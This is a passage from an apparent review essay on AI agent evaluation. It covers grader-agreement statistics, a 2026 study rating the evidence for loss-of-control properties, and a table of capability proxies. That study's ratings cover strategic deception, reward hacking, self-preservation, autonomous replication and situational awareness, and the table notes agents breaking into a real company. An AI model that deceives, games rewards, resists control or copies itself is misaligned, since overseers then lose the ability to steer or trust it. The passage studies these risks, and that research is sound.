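If two graders each fail 90% of runs, they would agree on 82% of runs by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.17. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents report no such statistic. He and three language models coded the papers separately, and their codes largely matched on this point.

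He also estimates that about 80% of the papers use the wrong statistic, report it incompletely or leave it out. That figure is weaker, since the four coders' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%, and he had picked papers to illustrate known failings. Many of the 26 papers grade by automated tests alone, so they had no second grader to compare. Even so, a reader can't tell whether a person would have judged the runs the same way. The maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench patches are an example of a human check on automated grading.

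#### Loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, review 19 studies. By loss of control they mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They look for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to this, such as strategic deception, and ask three questions about each study:

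- Does it measure the property it claims to measure (construct validity)?
- Does it cover the whole property (content validity)?
- Do its findings apply outside the experiment (external validity)?

Three reviewers independently answered each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" makes a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, if most answers are "proceed with caution", the study makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what it found. If most are "reasonable", the study makes the property highly plausible or highly implausible.

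Six of the eight properties came out as weakly plausible: agency, strategic deception, reward hacking, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralization (pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting). Autonomous replication was speculative, because one study found evidence for it and another against it. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was weakly implausible.

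These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and "weakly plausible" doesn't mean "unlikely". External validity was the most common weakness. Because some studies covered several properties, the reviewers gave 25 ratings for it, and none was "reasonable". Two METR studies of how well agents complete tasks by themselves counted as evidence of agency. One got "caution" on all three questions, and the other was rated insufficient on construct validity.

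The rules are clear enough for anyone to reapply, but they discard a lot of information. A study with one serious flaw gets the same label as a study with three. More generous scoring could change the verdict on situational awareness to "weakly plausible". That verdict may also be out of date, because Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, before Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized a benchmark.

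Some of the missing evidence may never be collected. The most realistic test of whether an agent can copy itself across the internet would be to let it try, which no responsible laboratory would do. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should fund better tests rather than dismiss the risk because the evidence is weak. That seems right, because requiring strong evidence before regulators act would fail for the properties that are too dangerous to test realistically.

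### The main proxies compared

The formulas from agent foundations have the least evidence that they predict effects outside the test, partly because their designers were looking for definitions, not forecasts. Coding benchmarks have the most, including a measurement of their error.

| Proxy | What it tracks | Choice it is most sensitive to | Best evidence that it predicts anything | Decision it can support |
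|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power in bits | How improbable a result was by default | Default distribution | Little for AI agents | Comparing results on a task with known default probabilities |
| POWER | How well a perfect agent could do from a given position | Distribution of goals | Theorems about simple models | Comparing positions when the likely goals are known |
| Effective empowerment | How much an agent's actions affect later states | Mix of goals and environments | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward on three websites, but a reversed order in retail tasks | Choosing which runs to inspect |
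| Training compute | Computation used in training | Which operations count | Larger models usually do better on benchmarks | Choosing which models to test first |
| Coding benchmark score | Patches that pass automated tests | The grader | About half of passing patches would satisfy maintainers, after adjustment | Shortlisting agents for a trial |
| Time horizon | Length of well-specified tasks an agent can complete | Success rate and set of tasks | Same order as the ECI for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 | Following progress over several years |
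| Epoch Capabilities Index | What many benchmark scores have in common | Mix of benchmarks | Same order as the time horizon for those three models | Comparing generations of models |
| Biology question score | Knowledge of laboratory work | Who uses the answers, and where | Large gains for novices on computer tasks, uncertain gains in the laboratory | Deciding whether to add safeguards or run a laboratory trial |
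| Cyber range result | Break-ins on simulated networks | Defenders, budget and number of agents | Agents have broken into a real company, though nobody knows the success rate | Restricting access before release |
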